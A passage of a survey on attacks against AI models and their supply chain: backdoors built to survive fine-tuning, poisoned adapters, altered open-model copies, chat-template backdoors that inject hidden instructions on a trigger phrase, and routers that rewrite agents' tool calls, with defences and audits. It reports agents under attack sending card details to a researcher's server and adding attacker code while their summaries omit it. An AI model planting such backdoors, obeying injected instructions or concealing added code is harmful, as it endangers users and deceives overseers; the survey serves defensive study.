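Poison-then-Hide works only if the attacker anticipates the kind of task the user will train on and collects pictures in which the target class looks much as it does in the user's. Jin's team tested this with an encoder poisoned for photographs of house numbers. The flip rate was 45.2% when the user also trained on house numbers but 0.04% when the user trained on handwritten digits, although that task had the same ten answers and the model learned it almost perfectly.

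The attack is much less sensitive to the amount of data. With 3,000 pictures of house numbers, the attacker succeeded 55.3% of the time against a user who had about 200 times as many. The attack also succeeded 55.0% of the time in the one LoRA setup that the team tried. However, fine-tuning removed the backdoor if the user's dataset included correctly labeled copies of most of the pictures that the attacker had poisoned. An attacker who copies pictures from a popular public dataset runs that risk.

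A general-purpose encoder with a backdoor for tumour detection would therefore threaten hospitals that use it to detect tumours, but probably not a company that uses it to sort aerial photographs. The attacker doesn't need to know which hospital will download it.

### A trigger that further training reinforces

Users may fine-tune a language model several times as their needs change. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor called P-Trojan to last through these repeated rounds. They aimed to make the user's training reinforce the backdoor. The trigger already works in the released model, so the backdoor isn't dormant.

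P-Trojan applies the idea behind Kurita's gradient penalty to the choice of trigger. For a candidate trigger, the attacker calculates two gradients: G_c for the ordinary task and G_b for the backdoor. The attacker then looks for the words or word pieces that maximise

cosine similarity = (G_b · G_c) ÷ (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

This value is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If they roughly agree, a training step that improves the ordinary task should also improve the backdoor. A language model has too many weights to compare their gradients easily, so Cui and colleagues calculate gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs instead. After choosing a trigger of 3 to 15 tokens, they plant the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

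A trigger made of rare tokens had a similarity of 0.20, and one round of clean training reduced its attack success rate from 100% to 70%. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

In the main experiment, the backdoor made a model refuse to judge the sentiment of a film review. The user first trained the model on clean reviews, then on mathematics and programming mixed with some of the earlier reviews. The table gives the success rate at release, after the clean reviews, and after the other tasks.

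| Attack | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 46% / 0% / 0% | 87% / 4% / 2% |
| Trigger optimised for immediate success | 100% / 4% / 17% | 100% / 77% / 29% |
| BadEdit, which edits weights directly | 53% / 54% / 52% | 49% / 53% / 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Cui and colleagues state in their introduction that representative earlier methods lose 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, but their detailed results vary much more. On these two models, the rare-token triggers lost nearly all their effectiveness. BadEdit lost almost none, but even before fine-tuning it had worked no more than about half the time.

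P-Trojan's perfect score also depends on the reviews that the user mixed into the later training, which people do to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without the reviews, the Qwen model's accuracy on them fell to 81% and the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. Training that preserves the model's skill at the attacked task therefore seems to preserve the backdoor too.

The poisoned Qwen model scored 41% on the mathematics test after all this training, while a clean model with the same training scored 59%, so the attack may have reduced accuracy enough for a user to notice. A detector called BadActs, which examines a model's internal activity, caught 99% of the inputs with the trigger but also flagged 10% of normal ones. The experiments covered only models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

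### Searching for words instead of outputs

Fine-tuning can also make backdoors harder to detect. It changes the model's features, so a defender's earlier record of how they look when a trigger is present goes out of date. Zhao and colleagues' defence, Patronus, relies instead on the trigger words staying the same however much the weights change.

Patronus searches for several triggers at once. Besides a sharp change in a text's representation, it looks for two other signs: a trigger brings different texts close together, and different triggers send texts to different places. To choose the next word to try, Patronus estimates the effect of replacing the current candidate t with another word w:

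estimated change in search error = (e_w − e_t) · ∇L

Here e_w and e_t are the words' embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of the search error at the current word. The program switches to the word with the lowest estimate and repeats the process. Once the search finds triggers, the defender can block inputs that contain them, or train the model to treat a text the same way whether or not it contains a trigger.

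This training worked well on BERT. It cut the success rate of one version of Shen's attack on film reviews from 100% to 7.7%, close to the 8.0% error of a model without a backdoor. The search raised no false alarms on 15 clean models. In backdoored models, it found nearly all single-token triggers and 77% to 86% of those that were longer words. Only about half of the words it flagged in these models were triggers the researchers had planted, but training on the extra words did little harm.

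Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus on backdoors that tie a trigger to a fixed representation, but not on FAB, Poison-then-Hide or P-Trojan. The basic form of FAB has no trigger words to find. Poison-then-Hide uses an image pattern as its trigger, whereas Patronus searches text. P-Trojan uses a text trigger that is active from the start, but the trigger can be a string of 15 unrelated tokens, and the backdoor targets a particular answer instead of a fixed representation. A user looking for a dormant backdoor in a language model would probably do better to run the search after fine-tuning, when the trigger has begun to work.

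### Merging shared adapters

LoRA adapters give attackers another way in, because people download them from strangers and combine them. LoRA leaves a block of the base model's weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, and multiplying them gives a correction the same size as W₀. The rank r sets how narrow they are, and α sets the strength of the correction. An adapter file contains only B and A, so it is small and easy to share. In the simplest kind of merge, a user who wants a model good at both mathematics and programming adds the corrections from two adapters to the same base.

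When adapters are merged, the resulting model may inherit a backdoor from one of them. *LoRATK* (2024) tested this by merging a clean mathematics adapter with a backdoored programming adapter. A backdoor meant to insert chosen content worked 55% of the time after the merge, compared with 0% when both adapters were clean. The merged model's scores on its two tasks fell slightly, from 0.314 to 0.307 and from 0.228 to 0.206.

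Unlike the compression and fine-tuning attacks, merging spreads an existing backdoor and doesn't have to activate it. It still makes testing harder, because one backdoored adapter is enough to compromise the merged model, even if the user has thoroughly checked the base model and the mathematics adapter.

An attacker can also combine adapters with compression. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, the attacker publishes only an adapter, for use with a genuine base model that the user has compressed. The attacker doesn't know which compression settings the user chose, and changes neither the compression method nor the base model, so a fingerprint check on the base model would find nothing wrong.

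### Traits passed on through numbers

Companies often train one model on text written by another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on a trait that the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and explains when the effect occurs.

In one experiment, researchers tell a model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, so a person screening the data for harmful content would see only numbers. They then train a second model, which was not given the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of these lists. After training, the second model names the cat as its favourite animal more often than before.

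A small share of the numbers seems to explain the effect. The first model's preference for cats slightly changes which number it picks next. Earlier work cited by Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears if training skips the places where the two models would have chosen differently. When the second model learns to imitate those choices with a small adapter, the easiest correction apparently also changes its preference for animals.

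The effect was strongest at an adapter rank of 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and it weakened at lower and higher ranks. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. They found no effect for dolphins, and none in Llama 3.1 for any animal they tried.

The hidden instructions that accompany a conversation also have to match between training and testing. When both used the Qwen model's standard instructions, the model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers at the best rank, up from 8.9% before training. When the test used no instructions, the figure was about 13%. The word "Qwen" in the standard instructions worked much like a trigger. Most of the effect remained when the researchers switched the adapter on only at that word, and very little remained when they switched it off only there.

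Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it isn't clear whether the same explanation applies. Nief and colleagues warn that attackers might hide signals in training data this way, but they consider the method unreliable. The attacker would have to guess the user's model, adapter size and instructions. The experiments also transferred a preference for an animal, which is very different from making a model give a wrong answer the attacker chose.

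## 2023 to 2026: altered copies of open models

People download whole models from strangers as readily as they download adapters. An attacker can take an open model, change a small part of it and publish the result. This takes much less skill and computing power than building a dormant backdoor, and the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's systems. The main difficulty is getting someone to download the altered copy.

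### How an open model reaches its users

Developers usually publish open models on Hugging Face, where each model has its own folder of weights, settings and sometimes code. A model's full name combines the name of the account that published it with the model's own name, as in "EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B", and a program can fetch the model using only that full name. Google and Microsoft also list many Hugging Face models in the catalogues of their cloud services.

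After a developer releases an open model, other people compress the files and upload the results under their own accounts. Most of them use GGUF, a format that packs everything needed to run a model into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of the compressed models there. Many users therefore run a file that the model's developer neither made nor checked.

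A faithful copy is hard to tell from an altered one. Compression changes the weights, so even an honestly made compressed copy never matches the developer's published fingerprint. Users tend to rely on download counts instead. MITRE notes that the attacker in a "rug pull" can build up these counts with harmless releases.

### PoisonGPT and the first man on the moon

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security demonstrated the attack in *PoisonGPT*, using GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. Their altered copy answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to set foot on the moon, but it answered a question on another subject correctly.

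They made the change with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published method for rewriting single facts. ROME picks one table of weights W in the middle of the network and adds a small correction made from two lists of numbers, u and v:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

If x is the list of numbers that reaches this part of the network, the edited table produces

W′x = Wx + u(v · x)

ROME sets v so that v · x is large when the text is about the first man on the moon and close to zero for most other subjects, and it sets u to push the output towards the new answer. On those other subjects, the added term u(v · x) almost disappears and the model behaves as before. The change has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, but it is already merged into the weights, so the user sees no separate file.

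Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the account name "EleuterAI", missing the "h" in EleutherAI. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the correct name, so the deception relied on users mistyping the name or overlooking the missing letter. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention that the model spread false information. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers announced what they had done. The experiment showed that such a model could be published, but did not measure how many people would have been deceived.

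The altered model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was stealthy, because ToxiGen tests how models deal with toxic statements about groups of people, and learning a false fact about the moon is unlikely to change those results. A test of general knowledge would have been more informative, but it would have exposed the edit only if it included a question about the moon landing. Mithril Security had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a product to certify where models come from.

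### Taking over an abandoned name

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name again. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's full name, and every program that requested that name would download it. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in the code of thousands of open-source projects.

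An invented company, DentalAI, illustrates the risk. Its model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that use the model stop working, and their owners have a chance to notice. The danger is greater if another company buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working unchanged. If DentalAI's old account is later deleted and an attacker registers the name, the redirection stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model, without users seeing an interruption at any point.

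Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models. Its catalogue still offered several models that Google had verified as ready to use, although their publishers' accounts no longer existed. Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the old account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection to their own server. When they deployed the model through Google's catalogue, the code ran and gave them access to the isolated environment that hosted it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

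Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose publishers have disappeared. They warned that anyone else who fetches models by name alone was still at risk. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping their own copy of a model or by requesting an exact version by its fingerprint.

The demonstration planted remote-access code and did not change the model's answers. An attacker who controls the name can change any file in the folder, and could just as easily upload a working dental model that misses certain cavities. That model would contain no malicious code for a malware scanner to find.

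### Unlocked registries

Companies often package a model with the software that runs it in a file called a container image. They keep these images in a private store called a container registry, and their servers fetch them automatically. *Silent Sabotage*, by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, reports that a scan of the public internet found 8,817 private registries that anyone could open without a password. About 70% of them (6,259) also appeared to accept uploads.

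Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from how the servers responded to requests, without trying to upload anything. An independent researcher whose figures they cite found 4,569 open registries and managed to upload harmless images to 3,719 of them (81%), so the estimate of 70% is believable.

The images contained 1,453 different AI models. Some belonged to companies that sell systems for recognising faces and spotting traffic offences to cities. Almost half were in the ONNX format, which stores the weights unencrypted and has no built-in check that a file is genuine. An attacker can change the weights, add or remove layers, or alter the step that prepares an image for the model.

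Oliveira and Fiser then carried out an attack on a mock-up. They downloaded an image, extracted its model, changed some of the weights, repackaged everything and put it back in the registry under the old name. The next server to fetch the image would have run the altered model. The case study reports a simulation that changed weights without touching any training data, although Trend Micro later described it as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". It doesn't report that anybody had tampered with the exposed models. MITRE labels this kind of registry attack "Demonstrated", one level below "Realized".

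In this attack, the company's servers fetch the model by its correct name from its own store. Unlike a victim of PoisonGPT, the company could not have avoided the attack by choosing more carefully when it downloaded the model.

### What a chat template does at each request

All the attacks described so far change a model's weights or add malicious code. Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can get similar control by changing only the chat template. In a GGUF file, the template is text stored among the model's settings, and the attacker can replace it with ordinary tools.

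A conversation reaches the model's software as a list of messages, each with a role. The "system" message contains instructions from whoever runs the service, the "user" messages come from the person asking, and the "assistant" messages are the model's earlier answers. The model itself takes one continuous string of tokens as input, so at every request the template joins the messages and inserts markers showing where each one starts and who wrote it. Templates can include conditions and loops because they also have to handle pictures, tools and optional features.

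An attacker can use a condition to look for a trigger. Let m be the conversation, T(m) the text that the genuine template makes from it, τ the trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction. The altered template produces

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so testing its behaviour without the trigger can't reveal the change. When the trigger appears, users still don't see the change, because chat programs don't normally show the text that the template produces.

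The altered template gives π authority by placing it in the system part of the text, ahead of any instructions from the company running the model. Developers train chat models to give system instructions priority over what users write, and a model cannot determine who wrote those instructions. Filters for malicious instructions usually inspect the user's message or retrieved documents. The template adds π after those inspections, so they don't check it.

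Fogel and colleagues chose triggers that people would type anyway, such as "please answer precisely". The victim therefore supplies the trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything after uploading the file.

### The test on 18 models

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the genuine or the altered template, and with or without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers in a confident tone.

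| Model | Accuracy with the genuine template | Accuracy with the altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

When either the trigger or the altered template was missing, accuracy changed by only 1.7 percentage points on average. These changes probably come from the trigger phrase, which can affect an answer even with an unaltered template.

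Some errors were more convincing than others. One model said that the father of the inventor Nikola Tesla had wanted his son to become a doctor. He had wanted him to become a priest, but few readers would notice the mistake. The same model also gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, which many people would know is wrong.

In a second test, the trigger was "include references if relevant", and the hidden instruction told the model to include a link the attacker had chosen. The link appeared in about 90% of answers when it was visible, and in 81% when the model had to hide it in a part of the answer that web browsers don't display. When the link had to be encoded, it appeared in 67% of answers, mostly those from larger models. Fogel and colleagues' headline figure of more than 80% fits the first two versions but not the third. No model produced the link without the trigger.

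The attack worked about equally well in four popular programs for running models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Only three of the 18 models ran on all four, though the abstract of the shorter conference version, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, could give the impression that all of them did. The result is still plausible for the others, since each program gives the model the text that the template produces.

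The attack tends to work better on models that follow instructions well. In the Llama family, accuracy under attack fell steadily from 19.2% for the smallest model to 0.2% for the largest. However, the newer Qwen3 models resisted the attack better than the older Qwen2.5 models. Fogel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that good instruction-following is the cause.

### When the model can act

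An agent running an altered model can do harm directly, whereas a false answer does harm only if a person believes it. Fogel and colleagues put an altered template into a model that controlled a web browser, then told the model to buy two items from a mock shop. The words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on any checkout page, triggered the attack. In all four trials of this task, the agent sent the buyer's card details, which were invented, to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials of a different task that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing to the server.

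They also attacked a coding agent. In all five trials, when the user asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent did the work but also added a line that loaded a program from the attacker's server. The line would run in the browser of everyone who later visited the site, and the agent's summary did not mention it.

These trials were few and showed only that the attack is possible. Two larger benchmarks gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, which measures whether attackers can divert an agent from its task, the attack succeeded 60.9% of the time with a Mistral model, 68.9% with GPT-OSS and 19.2% with Qwen3. Qwen3 scored low because it often ran out of space while reasoning or its reasoning covered only the user's task, not because it was cautious.

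Fogel and colleagues state that the attack bypassed every defence the benchmarks offered. On the second benchmark, however, a warning to ignore injected instructions cut the attack's success rate with the Mistral model from 83.0% to 36.2%. The agent with this warning also failed all its legitimate tasks, which made it unusable.

### BadTemplate

Also in February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues studied a simpler version of the attack in *BadTemplate*. Their template adds the same sentence to the system instructions at every request, telling the model to choose a certain label if the text contains the trigger. The template itself contains no condition, so the model has to spot the trigger.

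This makes the attack less reliable and easier to notice. The table shows how often models gave the attacker's label on six-class, four-class and two-class tasks when the trigger was the meaningless word "cf". The test texts came equally from all classes, including the attacker's, so each column heading gives the chance rate for comparison.

| Model | Film reviews (chance 50%) | News topics (chance 25%) | Amazon products (chance 16.7%) |
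|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 99.6% | 100.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 95.3% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Small, 22 billion | 100.0% | 49.4% | 16.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 47.0% | 79.4% | 30.7% |

Two of these results are no better than chance. The extra sentence can also affect clean texts, because the model reads it every time. Mistral Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77.3% to 51.8%, close to guessing. Fogel's version avoids this problem by leaving the text unchanged until the trigger appears.

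BadTemplate worked at least 91% of the time on three commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But outsiders can't change those models' templates, so Wang and colleagues put the sentence in the system instructions instead. The result shows that these models obey such an instruction, which would matter if an intruder or somebody working for a model's provider changed the instructions there.

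Wang and colleagues found that, on all five datasets they tested, the malicious sentence worked better in the system instructions than in the user's message. This directly confirmed one of Fogel's arguments.

### Looking for altered templates

Both teams uploaded malicious templates to Hugging Face, and its automatic scanners raised no warning because the templates contain no malware or unsafe code. Fogel and colleagues had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for checking what they download.

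A template is easier to inspect than weights because a person can read it. The simplest check is to compare it line by line with the original developer's template. This finds any addition, but also flags the many harmless changes people make to get a model working with their own software. Fogel and colleagues suggest searching for templates that check the user's message for particular words and then add system instructions. An attacker could hide that pattern by encoding the trigger words.

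Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge 40 malicious templates, five times each. It never flagged 35 of them, but it raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and current models might do much better.

Companies can also use a template's position to protect a model. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that mark the user's message as untrusted and remove any text that imitates a system instruction. In tests on one model per family, combining these templates with a safety-minded system message increased the refusal rate for malicious requests by an average of 12.5%, and the models still answered every harmless question. Such a template protects against a hostile user, but not against somebody who replaces it.

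### Has anyone done this for real?

The best evidence comes from a survey by the software company Splunk. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson set out to read the templates of all 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026, which came from more than 2,500 accounts. To save time, Hodgkinson's program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the settings are. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson examined about 50 different templates and found nothing malicious. Where the template inside a file differed from the one on the model's page, somebody had usually adapted it for different software.

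This is reassuring, but the count is puzzling, because Fogel and colleagues found 3,130 distinct templates on the same site three months later, about 60 times as many. The site's growth can't explain the gap, so the two surveys must have counted differently. Splunk's method of removing duplicates may have grouped together templates that were not identical, which could hide a ten-line backdoor in a template of several hundred lines. Splunk's survey also covers only one month and one site, so it would have missed a file that somebody uploaded and deleted before January, or sent directly to a victim.

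MITRE added altered templates to ATLAS in July 2026 with the label "Demonstrated", which fits this evidence. Its new entry for publishing poisoned models is labeled "Realized", but that entry also covers models that carry ordinary malicious code.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher lists the fingerprint of every file in the model's folder and signs the list with a secret key. Users check the list with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one weight or one character of a template has changed. A fingerprint alone is weaker, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the fingerprint beside it.

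In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool for signing models. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue. But Fogel and colleagues found that people share GGUF files without signatures or any record of who built them. At an OWASP conference in November 2026, Fogel and Omer Hofman released a scanner for templates and proposed making the template a separate, signable item in CycloneDX, a standard format for listing the parts of software. A template could then carry its own signature when somebody repackages the model.

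How much a signature would help depends on the attack:

| Altered copy | Would checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Lookalike account | Only if the user insists on the real developer's key, since the impostor can sign too |
| Reused account name | Yes, if the user already has the original publisher's key |
| Image changed in a company's registry | Yes, if the server checks before running it and the key is kept elsewhere |
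| Altered template in a compressed copy | Only if somebody trustworthy signed that compressed copy |
| Model poisoned before the publisher signed it | No |

Compressed copies are the largest gap, because the developer's signature covers only the original files. The person who compresses a model can sign the result, but users then have to trust that person. If that person also published the exact software and settings, somebody else could repeat the compression, which takes far less computing than training, and compare fingerprints. The developer could also compress and sign the popular versions itself.

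A valid signature shows only that someone signed the model with the publisher's key. The model could still be poisoned if the publisher is malicious, built on a corrupted base model, or lost control of the key. Egashira's models would pass a signature check at full precision, then turn harmful when the user compressed them on their own computer.

Huynh and Hardouin point out that nothing ties a model's weights to the data and code that supposedly produced them. Repeating the training would not confirm the link, since small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights, and few people could afford it anyway. Their company's answer was to run the training on secure hardware that issues a certificate linking the finished weights to a particular dataset and program. The certificate would expose an edit made after training, as in PoisonGPT, but a model that an honest developer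 had trained on web pages containing a few hundred poisoned documents would still receive a valid one.

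## 2025 to 2026: tampering with a model in service and with its answers

A signature on a model's files protects them only until somebody loads the model. After that, an attacker can corrupt the copy in the computer's memory or change the model's answers on their way to the user. The company running the service can also use a different model from the one the customer chose. People who use a model over the internet can't check for any of this directly, because they see only the text that comes back.

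### Why encryption does not protect an answer from a router

Many programs reach language models through a router, a third-party service that forwards requests to model providers and returns their answers. A customer needs only one account to use many companies' models and can switch when one provider fails. Routers can also be cheaper, and some serve countries that the providers don't.

Programs normally encrypt this traffic with TLS, which stops outsiders from reading or changing data between two endpoints, but the router is itself an endpoint. It decrypts the customer's request and forwards it to the provider over a separate encrypted connection, and the answer returns the same way. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the whole conversation therefore exists as readable text inside the router. Checking the router's certificate more strictly doesn't help,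 because a certificate only confirms that the customer has reached the router they chose.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of this danger. Crosley's detailed commentary, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its access from an aggregator, the aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company that hosts the model. Each of these businesses can read and change everything that passes through it, but the developer has dealt only with the reseller.

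### How an altered command reaches a computer

Tampering is most dangerous when the customer's program is an agent. The model can't run anything on the customer's computer, so it writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and gives it instructions, and the agent carries out the call.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to install Requests, a popular library for the Python language:

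1. The agent sends the request to the router, which forwards it to the provider unchanged.
2. The provider's model returns a correct tool call to install "requests".
3. The router swaps two letters, so that the command installs "reqeusts", a package the attacker has already uploaded to the same public registry.
4. The agent finds that the tool call has the right format and runs it.
5. The attacker's package is now on the developer's computer, where later projects may use it too.

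A filter that allows downloads only from trusted sites would not stop this command, because the registry is a trusted site. The model and its provider both worked correctly, but the attacker altered the output, which here is a command instead of a diagnosis. OWASP calls this kind of tampering an output integrity attack.

Liu's threat model assumes an honest provider and a malicious router. The router can change tool calls or secretly copy passwords and keys from the traffic. It can also behave normally until some condition is met, much like a backdoored model before its trigger appears.

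### What 428 routers did

Liu's team bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They connected a coding agent to each router, gave it realistic tasks in an isolated environment and ran every tool call that came back. They also exposed credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the key to a small Ethereum wallet to the routers, then watched for anyone using them.

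| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run the attacker's command or install the attacker's package | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

About 2% of the routers altered commands. One malicious router among the 28 paid ones is too few to show whether paying makes a customer safer. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could test each router for only a limited time. One router altered commands only after 50 requests, so a short test would have missed it. Another did so only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go.

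These figures describe a market for cheap resold access, most of it in Chinese-language communities. According to Crosley, the study left out enterprise services, so the figures don't show how often large commercial routers tamper with answers.

A benign router can also pass traffic to a malicious one. The researchers set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people soon began sending live traffic through them. The decoys handled 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so an attacker running the decoys could have changed a command and expected it to run.

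Running your own router removes the unknown operator, but the router's software can still be compromised. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems. Help Net Security attributes the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package by mistake, while Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing token. The malicious versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, but the same access would have let the attackers change the model's answers.

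### Coding agents behind a dishonest router

Liu's team also built a malicious router and tested it with four agent programs. At least 99.6% of the altered tool calls arrived in a valid format, but the test didn't measure how many the agents would run. Fu, Li and colleagues measured this in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, published in July 2026.

They wrote 400 malicious tool calls that stole data, planted bugs, installed bad packages or ran harmful code. They inserted each one into recorded work on three real programming tasks, which made 1,200 runs for every combination they tested. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The router altered the model's answer in one of four ways:

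- **Replacement:** it sent only the malicious tool call.
- **Addition:** it kept the answer and added the malicious call at the end.
- **Rewriting:** it inserted the call and used a language model to rewrite the explanation to match.
- **Regeneration:** it generated a new answer that included the call, with no visible join.

For regeneration, the router runs a model twice in parallel. One run sees the ordinary conversation, and the other also sees the malicious call and an instruction to include it. The router draws each new token from a mixture of the two:

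p(token) = 0.75 × p_attack(token) + 0.25 × p_clean(token)

This requires a model whose token probabilities the router can read, so it is more demanding than editing the provider's answer.

None of the agents blocked any malicious calls, whichever method the router used. The first tests used settings that let the agents act without approval, but several stricter settings did no better. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, is supposed to be read-only, but it relies on an instruction to the model. The router adds its tool call after the model has finished, so the instruction can't stop it. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but that request goes through the same router, which can tamper with the review.

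The tests excluded Claude Code's default setting, which asks a person for approval, so they don't show how often an attentive developer would spot a bad command. When the router replaced one answer during a task, the agent's success rate fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model, which suggests that a developer might not notice the replacement afterwards.

Fu and colleagues then tried two defences with Claude Code. A list of permitted websites and packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. A separate reviewing model, which the agent contacted without going through the router, blocked 39% to 64%. Reviews can also disrupt ordinary work, since more than half of the calls that one of the reviewing models blocked in the rewriting and regeneration tests were harmless.

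Liu's team had reported a much better result for a similar list, which blocked every attack in their test and wrongly stopped only 1% of harmless commands. The results probably differ because the two teams tested different attacks. Liu's all used an unlisted website or package, which is what the list checks for, while many of Fu's edited a file or introduced a bug. Liu's list also failed whenever the attacker moved the malicious code to a permitted site.

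### Paying for one model and receiving another

A service can also return an unaltered answer from the wrong model. The usual motive for this model substitution is money, since a seller can charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one.

In March 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of "shadow APIs". These unofficial services sell access to well-known companies' models without saying how they obtain it, often in countries where the companies don't offer it. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

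They tested three popular services in detail. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three. A hospital using one of these services could get many wrong answers from what it believed was a well-tested model.

A low score alone doesn't prove substitution, because a service might be unreliable or use poor settings. The researchers also used fingerprinting, in which they sent a model carefully chosen questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints (each a named model at a particular service), 11 failed the check, and another three differed substantially from the official model. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof. They chose the three services partly for their popularity,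 so the failure rate may not apply to the other 14 services.

Substitution can also mislead researchers. Models on these services had harmfulness scores ranging from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high. Safety researchers who used one of these services could therefore publish conclusions about a model they had not tested.

### Auditing a service from its text alone

A dishonest provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. An auditor then has to find a few answers from the cheaper model among many genuine ones.

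Honest services make this difficult because they run the same model in different ways. Each chooses a temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Some also exclude unlikely words, penalise repetition, add hidden instructions or store the weights less precisely to save memory. Services rarely document all these choices, so an auditor who compares every service with one reference copy could accuse an honest provider of fraud.

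*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a way to distinguish an honest change in settings from occasional model substitution. A change in settings tends to affect all the answers a little, while occasional substitution leaves most unchanged and makes a few stand out. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, but only the text of the service's answers.

The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and calculates how surprising its tokens are. The surprisal of a token is s_t = −log p(token), so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Some surprise is normal, and the model's own probabilities give the expected amount H_t and the variance σ_t². The score for the whole answer is

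z = Σ(s_t − H_t) ÷ √(Σσ_t²)

A typical answer scores near zero. A score above 3 means the text is far more surprising than the claimed model's usual answers.

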